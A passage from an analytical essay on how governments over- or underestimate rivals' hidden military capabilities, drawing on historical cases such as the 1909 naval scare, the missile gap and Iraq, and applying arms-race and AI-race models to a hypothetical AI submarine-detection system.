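A state can reasonably buy the hedge when the probability that the rival has the system is 4.5%, but it makes a mistake if ministers receive the navy's planning assumption as a finding that the system exists. At 4.5%, a measure that would save 800 is worth at most 36. If ministers think the system certainly exists, the measure seems to be worth 800, about 22 times as much. They might then approve a huge building programme, or even consider an attack, based on a judgment that originally justified only a cheap precaution.

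A milder version of the mistake counts caution twice. An analyst who believes the probability is 4.5% may report 50% to be safe, and the planners then multiply that by a loss of 1,000, which they chose because the danger is serious. The measure appears to be worth 400. The analyst should report the probability they actually believe, and the planners should account for caution in the losses.

Caution can also build up as reports pass between offices. Suppose four teams assess the rival's recordings, model, sensors and weapons, and each describes a level the rival has only a 10% chance of reaching. If the four outcomes are independent, the rival has a one in 10,000 chance of reaching all of them. The chance is higher if success in one area makes success in the others more likely, but it cannot exceed 10%. A summary that just combines the four descriptions will portray this unlikely rival, and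 a reader who has not seen the original reports may mistake it for the expected one.

Something similar seems to have happened in Britain before the Iraq war. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a section of the official Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes the 2004 Butler review on the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the government's agreed assessments. The review found signs that the committee had estimated Iraqi capabilities on an "over-cautious or worst case basis" and had not always said so. Leaders who don't know that an estimate is already a worst case may add a safety margin of their own.

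Public debate tends to strip out any remaining caveats. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) argues that policymakers who use intelligence to win public debates cannot tolerate cautious, conditional estimates, and press for conclusions that go well beyond the data. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), British and American officials' public statements on Iraq went far beyond the intelligence findings. A defence minister seeking money for quieter submarines would face the same temptation, because a 4.5% chance that a rival can find the current ones is a weak argument for the spending.

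Readers can misunderstand even careful wording. Jervis recounts that in November 1941 Washington told General Short, the American commander at Pearl Harbor, to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short took it to mean sabotage, which was his main worry. An admiral could similarly read "we cannot exclude a decisive system" as a warning when the analyst meant a 1% chance.

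One remedy is to display the doubts prominently. After the Butler review, the front page of each British assessment carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the underlying intelligence, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a later section of the inquiry's report.

### What pushes estimates up

Habits of mind are one reason estimates move toward the worst case. In an experiment Jervis describes, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, probably because their training had made them used to crime. He suggests that diplomats, whose job is to catch threats early, may be similarly quick to see aggression. The experiment cannot show which group of students judged better overall, and a service trained to notice danger will also miss fewer real dangers.

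Jervis also thought that leaders see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are. This tendency may matter a great deal for AI, where much of the evidence comes from civilians. A university paper on underwater sound, a navy contract for ocean data and a company's new seabed drone could be unrelated, but an analyst who expects a secret programme may mistake them for parts of one.

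Mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as one's own side does, can make the rival look more dangerous or less. A navy that would put a detection model into service as soon as it worked will expect its rival to have done so. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) described the opposite error, accusing American analysts of underestimating Soviet ambitions because they assumed that Soviet leaders, like American ones, regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. The panel was not neutral, since its organisers had deliberately picked people known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Still, its complaint shows that the direction of the error depends on which state is making the estimate. A government will tend to suspect a secret detection programme elsewhere if it has one itself, but may assume that nobody else can build one if it has tried and failed.

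Officials also have careers to protect. An analyst who misses a real threat may have to explain the failure to an inquiry, while few people investigate unnecessary hedges. If missing the threat would hurt the analyst 50 times as much as a false alarm, it is in the analyst's interest to raise the alarm whenever the threat's probability is above about 2%, regardless of how much the hedge would burden the country.

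Companies can also have a financial reason to exaggerate. A shipyard that would build quieter submarines benefits from a frightening estimate as much as the navy does. Companies selling sonar software want customers to believe that it will transform submarine hunting, so they may leave false alarms out of their sales material. An intelligence agency with little other information may treat a foreign company's advertising as evidence about a foreign navy.

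How much such interests matter is uncertain. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. It found no sign that senior officials' views of the enemy merely served their departments. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, and Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, kept defending their opposite views of Soviet intentions long after leaving office. In the 1930s, Britain's Foreign Office was more alarmed about Germany's intentions than the military chiefs were, although the armed forces had more to gain from rearmament. This is good evidence about how a few senior people judged intentions, but weaker evidence about the thousands of smaller judgments that go into an estimate of a weapon.

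Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence agencies, unlike political leaders, relied heavily on what they knew best, the rival's weapons, and inferred its intentions from them. American estimates were sometimes circular. Analysts predicted the Soviet Union's future forces from assumptions about its intentions, then used those predicted forces as evidence of its intentions.

An agency that thinks its rival is hostile may assume that the rival has built a detection model, and then cite the supposed model as a sign of hostility, without having learned anything new. This circular reasoning would be harder to correct with AI than with missiles. A photograph of an empty field would eventually contradict an exaggerated forecast of Soviet missiles, but no photograph can show that a rival lacks a detection model. Agencies may also fall back on what they can count, such as chips and contracts.

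### What pushes estimates down

Political leaders often resist their intelligence agencies' fears. Yarhi-Milo concluded that leaders "do not always assume the worst" about a rival's intentions, as they should under some theories of international politics. They tend to trust their own expectations and vivid personal impressions, especially those formed when meeting the other side's leaders. Reagan had fundamentally changed his mind about Soviet aims by mid-1988, after several meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, but the agencies' joint estimates did not change until mid-1989. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and got the impression that Hitler would keep his word.

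All three of Yarhi-Milo's cases involve Western democracies judging a rival's intentions, so they may not be a good guide to how Chinese leaders would judge an American model. But they suggest that a striking demonstration could influence a president more than a table of false-alarm rates. The demonstration could raise or lower the estimate, depending on whether the president sees the model succeed or fail.

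Complacency often comes from a belief that has worked well for years. Jervis cites an experiment in which people looked briefly at playing cards, some with the suits and colours reversed. They took longer to recognise the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Officials similarly need more and clearer evidence to notice something they do not expect. A navy whose submarines have been safe for 60 years will probably explain away the first sign that they no longer are. Jervis did not think this was always irrational, because nobody could hold a steady view while revising it for every odd report.

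Experts may be especially slow to accept a technology that works differently from their own. During the Second World War, Britain's leading rocket specialist said that a large object seen on German test stands could not be a rocket. He knew only solid-fuel rockets, which could not have worked at that size, but the German V-2 burned liquid fuel. The foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a standard work by a CIA veteran, warns against expecting more expertise to cure such failures. It suggests that analysts often took the mistaken premise from their own model of the world, even when they had information that should have made them question it. A sonar expert asked about a rival's AI may likewise know why older methods failed but have little idea what a new one can do.

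A low opinion of the rival makes such mistakes more likely. GeoGarage (2017), a blog on maps and the sea, describes how Western navies became so good at sonar that they neglected other ways of finding submarines. In a 1974 report, American intelligence analysts judged it unlikely that any of these would work at long range. The Soviet Union, whose poor electronics held back its sonar, developed a device to detect the wake a submarine leaves. This shows why weakness in the usual method is poor evidence that a rival has no method at all, although it does not prove the report wrong, since following a wake is different from finding a submarine far away. An American analyst who dismisses Chinese detection models because China has fewer chips would make a similar assumption.

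Repeated false alarms can also lower estimates. Betts notes that Israel's military command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was right about the danger in October but could not persuade his colleagues. He complained that, having been wrong in May, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers who were playing down the danger.

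## How past estimates of hidden capabilities turned out

These pressures can lead governments to either overestimate or underestimate a rival's hidden capabilities, so knowing about them isn't enough to tell which error is more common. For a few famous cases, historians can compare the estimate with what the rival really had.

### The British naval scare of 1909

In the early 1900s, Britain aimed to have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two naval powers combined. It had expected Germany to have 13 of the newest kind, called dreadnoughts, by the spring of 1912. In early 1909 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, concluded that Germany would have 17 and might have 21, compared with Britain's 18.

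The Admiralty had plenty of evidence about Germany's capacity to build battleships, as Seligmann shows in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. Naval officers at the British embassy in Berlin had toured German shipyards for years and found them large, modern and well run. Heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so the officers also watched the Krupp works at Essen, which grew by about five acres a year between 1903 and 1908. In July 1908, the head of British naval intelligence judged that Germany would soon be able to start eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty thought Britain could build six.

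In October a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had ordered two battleships about six months early. The British naval attaché confirmed the story. The following February Trevor Dawson, who worked for the arms company Vickers and also gathered information for the Admiralty, went to the Schichau shipyard in Danzig. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that workers had already begun the keel of a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, which was used in armour, for the second half of 1909. That was about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

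Because Germany had started ships early, the Admiralty inferred that Germany would also finish them early and was hiding this to overtake Britain. Seligmann thinks the admirals believed this, though some historians have suspected them of using the story to get more money. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, risked his career by demanding more ships, since he had got the job largely because he was expected to hold down naval spending. Several admirals threatened to resign. Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908, and after months of argument it ordered eight more.

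Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, fewer than the 13 Britain had expected before the naval scare. Germany had in fact ordered ships early, as Admiral Tirpitz, head of the German naval office, admitted in March 1909. He said he had wanted a better price. But German yards still took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship. The navy made hasty design changes, and the armour makers, who had a monopoly, delivered late. British visitors had seen the impressive workshops but knew little about these delays.

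The Admiralty may have had a harmless explanation from the start. Philip Dumas, the attaché until July 1908, later said he had told his superiors in August 1908 that German yards were starting construction early to avoid laying off workers in a slump. A letter the head of the navy wrote ten days after meeting Dumas supports his account. The Admiralty was also inconsistent about whom it trusted. It wanted independent confirmation of reports from one arms company's manager because his firm stood to gain from naval spending. Dawson's firm also stood to gain, but the Admiralty relied on him, probably because he was a former naval officer.

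British admirals were right about Germany's purpose. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) points to secret German documents showing that Tirpitz and the Kaiser built their fleet to challenge British sea power. But Britain misjudged how fast Germany would build ships because it inferred industrial output from the size and quality of German facilities. An analyst who estimates a rival's AI capabilities from its data centres could easily make the same mistake.

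### The bomber gap

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. Observers thought there were at least 20. Because some aircraft are always under repair, American analysts reckoned the Soviet Union might have 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official history, the ten were probably the only Bisons that existed.

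Analysts had expected Soviet factories to take until the end of the decade to mass-produce a jet bomber like the Bison. After the air show, they suspected a crash programme and sharply raised their production estimates. The US Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union already had nearly 100 Bisons. American supporters of air power had wanted more bombers for years, and Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts that the show strengthened their campaign.

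In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them. By 1958 the official projections had come down close to reality. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. It apparently never thought much of the aircraft, and it decided to concentrate on missiles instead.

### The missile gap

The next scare was about Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. American analysts could follow the test flights, but they found launchers only at test sites. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the main test range.

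Analysts had no Soviet missiles to count, so they tried to estimate how many Soviet planners would want. The official estimate of February 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, published by the Office of the Historian, calculated that 400 to 500 missiles ready to fire in mid-1961 could severely damage American bomber bases. The agencies saw no sign of the crash programme needed to build that many, and estimated 140 to 200. The Air Force agreed for 1961 but forecast far more missiles for later years, because it thought Soviet leaders would insist on decisive superiority.

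The table compares these forecasts with a September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, also published by the Office of the Historian. The actual numbers come from a CIA history in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

| Soviet ICBM launchers in the middle of | Agreed forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Agreed estimate, September 1961 | Air Force estimate, September 1961 | Actual number |
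|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1960** | 35 | 35 | | | 4 |
| **1961** | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 |
| **1962** | 250–350 | 385 | | about 100 | 38 |
| **1963** | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The 1960 forecast of how many ICBMs the Soviets would have in mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, partly because the first Soviet ICBM was too clumsy to deploy widely. Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to field only a few and wait for a better model. The Americans saw that the tests were continuing and took this as a sign that deployment would follow.

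The interests of the armed services also seem to have influenced the estimates. In an estimate later in 1960, the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, and the Air Force expected about 200. Bird and Bird note that the most exaggerated figures came from the service most likely to benefit from a large threat. This is stronger evidence of departmental bias than Yarhi-Milo found in officials' judgments of intentions. However, the Army and Navy also overestimated, even though they had reason to keep the figure low.

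The missile gap scare led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, it was ahead of the Soviet Union in ICBMs. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles had therefore weakened his own country's position.

Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on Soviet guided missiles, noticed early that the evidence did not fit a force of 500 missiles. Building one would have required numerous factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. The U-2 had not photographed much of the country, which could explain why nobody had found the launchers, but the lack of any sign of such a huge effort was much harder to explain.

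To settle the matter, the Americans had to show that the Soviet Union had few launchers anywhere in its enormous territory. President Eisenhower had stopped the U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. In August 1960, the first fully successful Corona spy satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

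American estimates of the Soviet ICBM force in the summer of 1961 ranged from "a few" missiles to 125, according to a memorandum from that year published by the Office of the Historian. By September, the intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many suspected sites were empty, but two of the five sites the agencies now considered confirmed or possible were in places nobody had suspected. Their new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers was probably still too high, but their forecast for 1963 was right.

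The agencies had also been right about shorter-range missiles. In September they estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for these, mostly within range of Europe, essentially the same as they had thought before the new evidence arrived.

### Forecasts that were too low

According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, American intelligence agencies in the 1960s underestimated future numbers of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had overestimated them in the 1950s. Forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for several years ahead because satellites could photograph silos already under construction. Analysts failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the American missile force. The United States kept its force at 1,054 ICBMs from 1967, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500.

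The strategist Albert Wohlstetter drew wide attention in 1974 by comparing the forecasts in American defence secretaries' annual reports with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that the forecasts had mostly been too low, and that often even the top of the forecast range was too low. He used this finding to attack the popular idea that exaggerated American estimates had driven an arms race. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, cites Wohlstetter's view that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but thinks the public had some reason to believe in one, because each country watched the other's weapons programmes almost desperately.

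Critics objected that Wohlstetter's figures began after the missile gap had closed, and that they counted launchers and bombers but left out systems American officials had exaggerated, such as Soviet missile defences. These are fair objections to any general claim about American estimates, but they do not show that the agencies always exaggerated. The CIA's own history supports Wohlstetter about the 1960s.

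The size of the mistake also depends on whether one measures it in missiles or as a share of the rival's force. An error of 300 missiles is enormous if the rival has four, but modest if it has 1,500. The CIA history makes this point about the 1960s forecasts, whose errors were a far smaller share of the Soviet force than those of earlier forecasts. A government deciding whether its rival could disarm it in a first strike may care less about the share than about whether the rival has passed some threshold.

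### Team B and the missing submarine detector

Complaints that US intelligence agencies had been too optimistic about the Soviet Union led to the Team B exercise in 1976. The extracts in National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) show that the panel had to decide whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than official estimates suggested. Its report concentrated on what Soviet leaders wanted and did not try to judge how likely they were to get it. A panel with this task can work honestly and still produce something quite different from a best estimate.

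American analysts knew that the Soviet Union was spending heavily on research into non-acoustic detection (finding submarines without using sound), but they had found no sign of a working system in service. Team B found this absence hard to understand after so much effort, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed such a system. A simpler explanation was that the research had not succeeded.

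It is hard to trace any decision to this part of the report. The United States had been funding a separate team since 1971 to look for every way an enemy might find its missile submarines, and in the 1980s a congressional committee recommended another study costing $10 million. Both cost much less than building a new class of submarine, and they could help even if no Soviet detector existed.

Team B was right to suspect a hidden capability, since the Soviet Union did develop SOKS, the wake detector that GeoGarage describes. But no public evidence shows that the Soviet Union could use SOKS or any other system to locate American missile submarines across an ocean. Team B also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235.

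A related American fear was that accurate Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American ICBMs in their silos. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) describes how supporters of new American missiles warned of a dangerous period from the early 1980s until those missiles were ready. They thought the Soviet Union might use its advantage to expand its influence even if it never attacked. In a summary on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008), Podvig concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force and that this "window of vulnerability" never existed.

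The United States could count Soviet missiles by satellite, but the number of American silos they would destroy depended on how they performed in a war that never took place. The window of vulnerability is therefore a closer parallel to a submarine-finding model than the missile gap is. Podvig also notes that an attack would have been extremely uncertain and would have left the United States with other nuclear forces. Fearon makes much the same objection about AI.

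### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western agencies knew that Iraq was buying equipment for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, but they underestimated how far its nuclear programme had advanced. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began, and United Nations inspectors later found more than 20.

With help from an Iraqi defector, the inspectors also discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, large devices that separate atoms using magnets. The United States had largely abandoned this method after the Second World War because it was slow and used a lot of electricity. Analysts were looking for equipment that a modern programme would use and had not expected such an old method.

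By 2002, American and British agencies were assessing Iraq's weapons programs without inspectors in the country, who had left in late 1998. Iraq had not accounted for all its old chemical and biological weapons, and it was buying strong aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges. A defector code-named Curveball said Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had probably stocked between 100 and 500 tons of chemical weapons agents. Most of them also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it was trying to buy aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets. The agencies also believed Iraq had mobile biological weapons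 laboratories, relying largely on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who turned out to have made up his story. The United States and Britain led an invasion in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The earlier underestimate of Iraq's weapons programs helped cause the later overestimate. Britain's Butler review found that analysts had tended to overreact to previous mistakes, and anyone who remembered the hidden calutrons had good reason to distrust a clean report from Iraq. Saddam Hussein also had some reason to leave Iran unsure whether he still had chemical weapons.

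Inspectors were gathering better information before the invasion of Iraq. They returned in November 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Governments that expected Iraq to hide its weapons could take the lack of evidence as a sign that it had hidden them well.

### Why famous errors are a poor sample

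These cases are famous because they led to scandals, expensive weapons or a war, so we can't use them to work out how often estimates go wrong. For example, the 1961 American estimate of Soviet shorter-range missiles held up, and few people outside the subject have heard of it, even though it was about as important to Europeans as the missile gap was to Americans.

The sample may also misrepresent which error is more common. An overestimate of something visible, such as battleships, becomes obvious when the ships fail to appear. An underestimate of a secret capability may never come to light unless the owner uses the capability or someone talks. The Soviet biological weapons programme is known partly because a laboratory director defected. But underestimates that end in a surprise attack become especially well known, and nobody knows which effect on the sample is larger.

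A fairer test would score every forecast in a long series, including the unremarkable ones. Wohlstetter tried to do this for one set of weapons, but the result depended heavily on the years he chose. American analysts look alarmist from 1957 to 1961 and complacent from 1962 to 1969, although many of the same people and offices made the forecasts in both periods.

### What separates the overestimates from the underestimates

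In most of the overestimates, analysts saw that the rival could build something and assumed that it would do so quickly and in large numbers. British analysts saw Germany's shipyards but missed that armour was arriving late. American analysts saw a working Soviet bomber and missile but did not know that Soviet leaders were unhappy with both. In the underestimates, analysts relied more on their own idea of what was sensible. They thought the Soviet Union would not pay for so many missiles, and they did not expect Iraq to use calutrons.

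In January 1960 the US defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said that intelligence agencies were now forecasting what the Soviet Union intended to build, rather than what it could build. The new method produced lower figures, but they were still far too high. Analysts who judge intentions can easily assume that a rival wants whatever they would want in its place.

Both kinds of reasoning could go wrong with AI. An analyst may overestimate a rival that has plenty of chips but too few trained crews, or overlook a small model that needs few chips.

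A clumsy early version may also be a weaker sign of delayed deployment for software than it was for weapons. The Soviet Union had to build each Bison and each ICBM, so it had good reason to wait for a better design. Because models are so easy to copy, a navy could install a mediocre one while developing the next.

### What corrected the errors, and whether it would work for software

Corona satellite photographs settled the missile gap question because launchers were large and had to stand somewhere in the Soviet Union, so the Americans could photograph the likely areas one by one and rule most of them out. Photographs of data centres cannot rule out the existence of an AI model in the same way.

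Inspectors in Iraq could look for heavy magnets, buildings with unusual power supplies and traces of enriched uranium. An inspector searching a computer centre for a secret sonar model would be looking for a file, which its owner could encrypt, rename or move abroad before the inspection. Inspectors might still learn something from records or staff, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model did not exist.

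Human sources have a mixed record. Penkovsky was right about Soviet missiles, and Curveball was wrong about Iraqi laboratories. Penkovsky's reports were easier to trust because they agreed with photographs the Americans were collecting separately. A source inside a rival's AI programme might know a great deal about how well a model works, but there may be no independent evidence to check the source's account against.

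Inlow's method is probably the most promising one to borrow. He asked what else the Soviet Union would need if it really had 500 missiles, and looked for that. A navy worried about a submarine-finding model could look for the sensors, cables, aircraft and weapons that a disarming attack would require. The method would help much less with hacking, which needs little special equipment besides computers.

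Some of these errors also became clear with time, but it took years. Britain had to wait three years to see how many dreadnoughts Germany would have in 1912, and belief in the missile gap lasted about four. A rival could replace an AI model several times in that period, so the first one might no longer be in use by the time analysts found out how well it had worked.

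## When a worst-case estimate leads to arming or attack

In the invented example, a state bought quieter submarines because it estimated a 4.5% chance that its rival could find the old ones. The rival can see the new submarines but not the calculation behind them, so it can't tell whether they are a precaution or part of a bid for a decisive system. A state that planned to disarm its rival would also want its own submarines to survive the fighting.

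Suppose the rival initially gives such a bid a 5% chance. It thinks that a state making a bid would build quieter submarines 90% of the time, and that a merely cautious state would do so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the state is making a bid is now

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.087.

The rival's estimate rises from 5% to about 8.7%. If the rival thought cautious states built quieter submarines as often as aggressive ones, its estimate would stay at 5%.

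How much the rival's estimate changes depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 1.8 here. The ratio is much higher for weapons that only an attacker needs, which is why Jervis thought it mattered so much whether offensive and defensive arms differ. If the state had shown restraint and built nothing, the rival's estimate would have fallen to about 1%.

Whether the rival responds depends on what it could lose. Suppose it can hedge on the same terms as the state, paying 10 units to prevent 80% of a loss.

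| Rival's loss without a hedge | Hedge pays above | After restraint (1.0%) | Before any news (5%) | After one buildup (8.7%) | After two (14.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5% | No hedge | No hedge | No hedge | Hedge |
| 200 | 6.25% | No hedge | No hedge | Hedge | Hedge |
| 1,000 | 1.25% | No hedge | Hedge | Hedge | Hedge |

When the loss is 200, the state's buildup causes the rival to arm. When it is 100, one buildup has no effect, and a second matters only if it is separate evidence. Two orders under the same shipbuilding plan give the rival little more evidence than one. When the loss is 1,000, the rival was already going to hedge, but restraint by the state would have removed the rival's reason to do so. The state should count that lost opportunity as a disadvantage of building its submarines.

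Now the state sees the rival's hedge. If it uses the same likelihoods, its estimate of the probability that the rival has a decisive detection system rises from 4.5% to about 7.9%. A second precaution would cost 10 units and prevent 80% of the remaining 200-unit loss, so it is worth buying only if that probability is above 6.25%. The state therefore now has a reason to buy a precaution that wasn't worth buying at 4.5%.

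The spiral stalls if the state takes into account that the rival was responding to its submarines. A cautious rival is more likely to hedge after seeing a buildup. If the state puts the chance that a cautious rival would hedge at 80% instead of 50%, its estimate rises only to about 5.1%, and it does not take the second precaution. States tend to underestimate how much they threaten others, so they will probably set this chance too low.

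Fear can also spread without any new information about a rival. In the arms race game in Baliga and Sjöström (2004), *Arms Races and Negotiations*, each side almost certainly prefers that neither arms, but each has a small chance of being a type that always arms. Under some conditions, that small chance makes an arms race certain. Suppose 5% of states always arm. A state that needs to be more than 95% sure of its rival's restraint will arm as well. If another 6% of states are that nervous, the chance of restraint falls to 89%, and states that would have settled for 90% also arm. Baliga and Sjöström found that talking beforehand can make an arms race very unlikely if committed armers are rare enough, even though neither side can prove what it says.

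### When knowing a rival's capability adds to the danger

If each side could see what the other's systems can do, many of these hedges would look unnecessary. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that in some races this knowledge makes disaster more likely. They model a race to build the first "true" AI, a general system so powerful that coming first matters enormously. The disaster is an accident caused by haste, and the model does not include war.

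Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

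With two teams, the safety that each chooses depends on what it knows. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, chooses μ/2e. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(1 + e). If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is the size of its lead. Safety cannot go above 1 in any of these cases. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

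| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take big risks, so the winner will have taken big risks only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes big risks whenever the other team is close behind, however capable the two are. If skill matters a great deal, a close race is more common than a race between two weak teams. But with less enmity, a leader needs a smaller lead to feel safe, and public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the bottom row.

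Worst-case inference could do similar harm. The model leaves out mistaken beliefs, but its formula suggests their effect. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses 80% safety. If it assumes the worst and thinks its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 10%. Choosing less safety might mean letting a detection model direct weapons before anyone has measured its false-alarm rate.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

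e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how reliably a small lead wins. When m is 1, a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time. When m is 50, it wins about 99% of the time. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

When m is low, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. A state that learns it is far behind has little reason to take risks, and even a close rival gains little by cutting corners. Public knowledge is more dangerous when m and enmity are both high, because two states that find they are nearly level can each hope to win by being slightly more reckless. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two when m reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. If the loser also tests its technology and can cause a disaster,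 both states take even less care.

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases. They argue that Soviet secrecy about missiles led the United States to believe it was far behind and to build up rapidly. The launch of Sputnik publicly revealed a small gap and started the space race. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and avoided a race. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

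These cases illustrate the model but don't really test it. Belief in the missile gap came partly from Khrushchev's boasts, and the model leaves out false claims by rivals. South Africa is an odd example of a small gap, since the two superpowers that opposed its programme had thousands of warheads. The paper's account of the atomic bomb is more persuasive on one point, since Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

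### Secret arming and deliberate doubt

Secrecy creates a different danger when a state can attack a rival's programme before it is finished. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model a state that can make a military investment large enough to shift the balance of power quickly. If its adversary can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its new power as an accomplished fact. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

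A simplified version shows why such attacks often hit the wrong target. Suppose the adversary loses 100 units if it attacks and 1,000 if the other state completes a secret programme. After finding no evidence, it does better by attacking only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the programme exists. The other state would arm more often if the adversary never attacked, and would gain nothing from arming in secret if it always did. When arming is neither clearly worthwhile nor clearly pointless, the two settle into a pattern in which the chance that the programme exists is exactly 10% and the adversary sometimes attacks. Nine in ten of those attacks hit a state that was not arming. If the adversary loses only 20 units by attacking, 49 in 50 do.

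The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 had some of these features. American leaders had incomplete evidence and expected a quick victory over a much weaker country, and the programmes they feared did not exist. But they also had other reasons to want to remove Saddam Hussein, so the invasion is weak evidence about how much the uncertainty mattered.

Saddam himself helped to maintain doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites a study of captured Iraqi records and interviews with officials. According to the study, when Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

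Their model has a big power known to have advanced weapons and a small power that may try to acquire them. The small power pays for a programme that may fail, then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who attacks whether or not the small power has weapons; or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed. The small power's leader has a small chance of being reckless enough to share the weapons with terrorists. An armed small power may stay silent because revealing its weapons could make it look reckless and invite an attack.

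Suppose that 40% of possible leaders of the big power are doves, 10% are hawks and the rest are opportunists, spread evenly from barely tempted to almost hawkish. A weapons programme costs the small power 10 units and works half the time. If the small power is attacked, it loses 50 units if it is unarmed and 10 if it is armed. Suppose also that inspections cost nothing and that reckless leaders are extremely rare.

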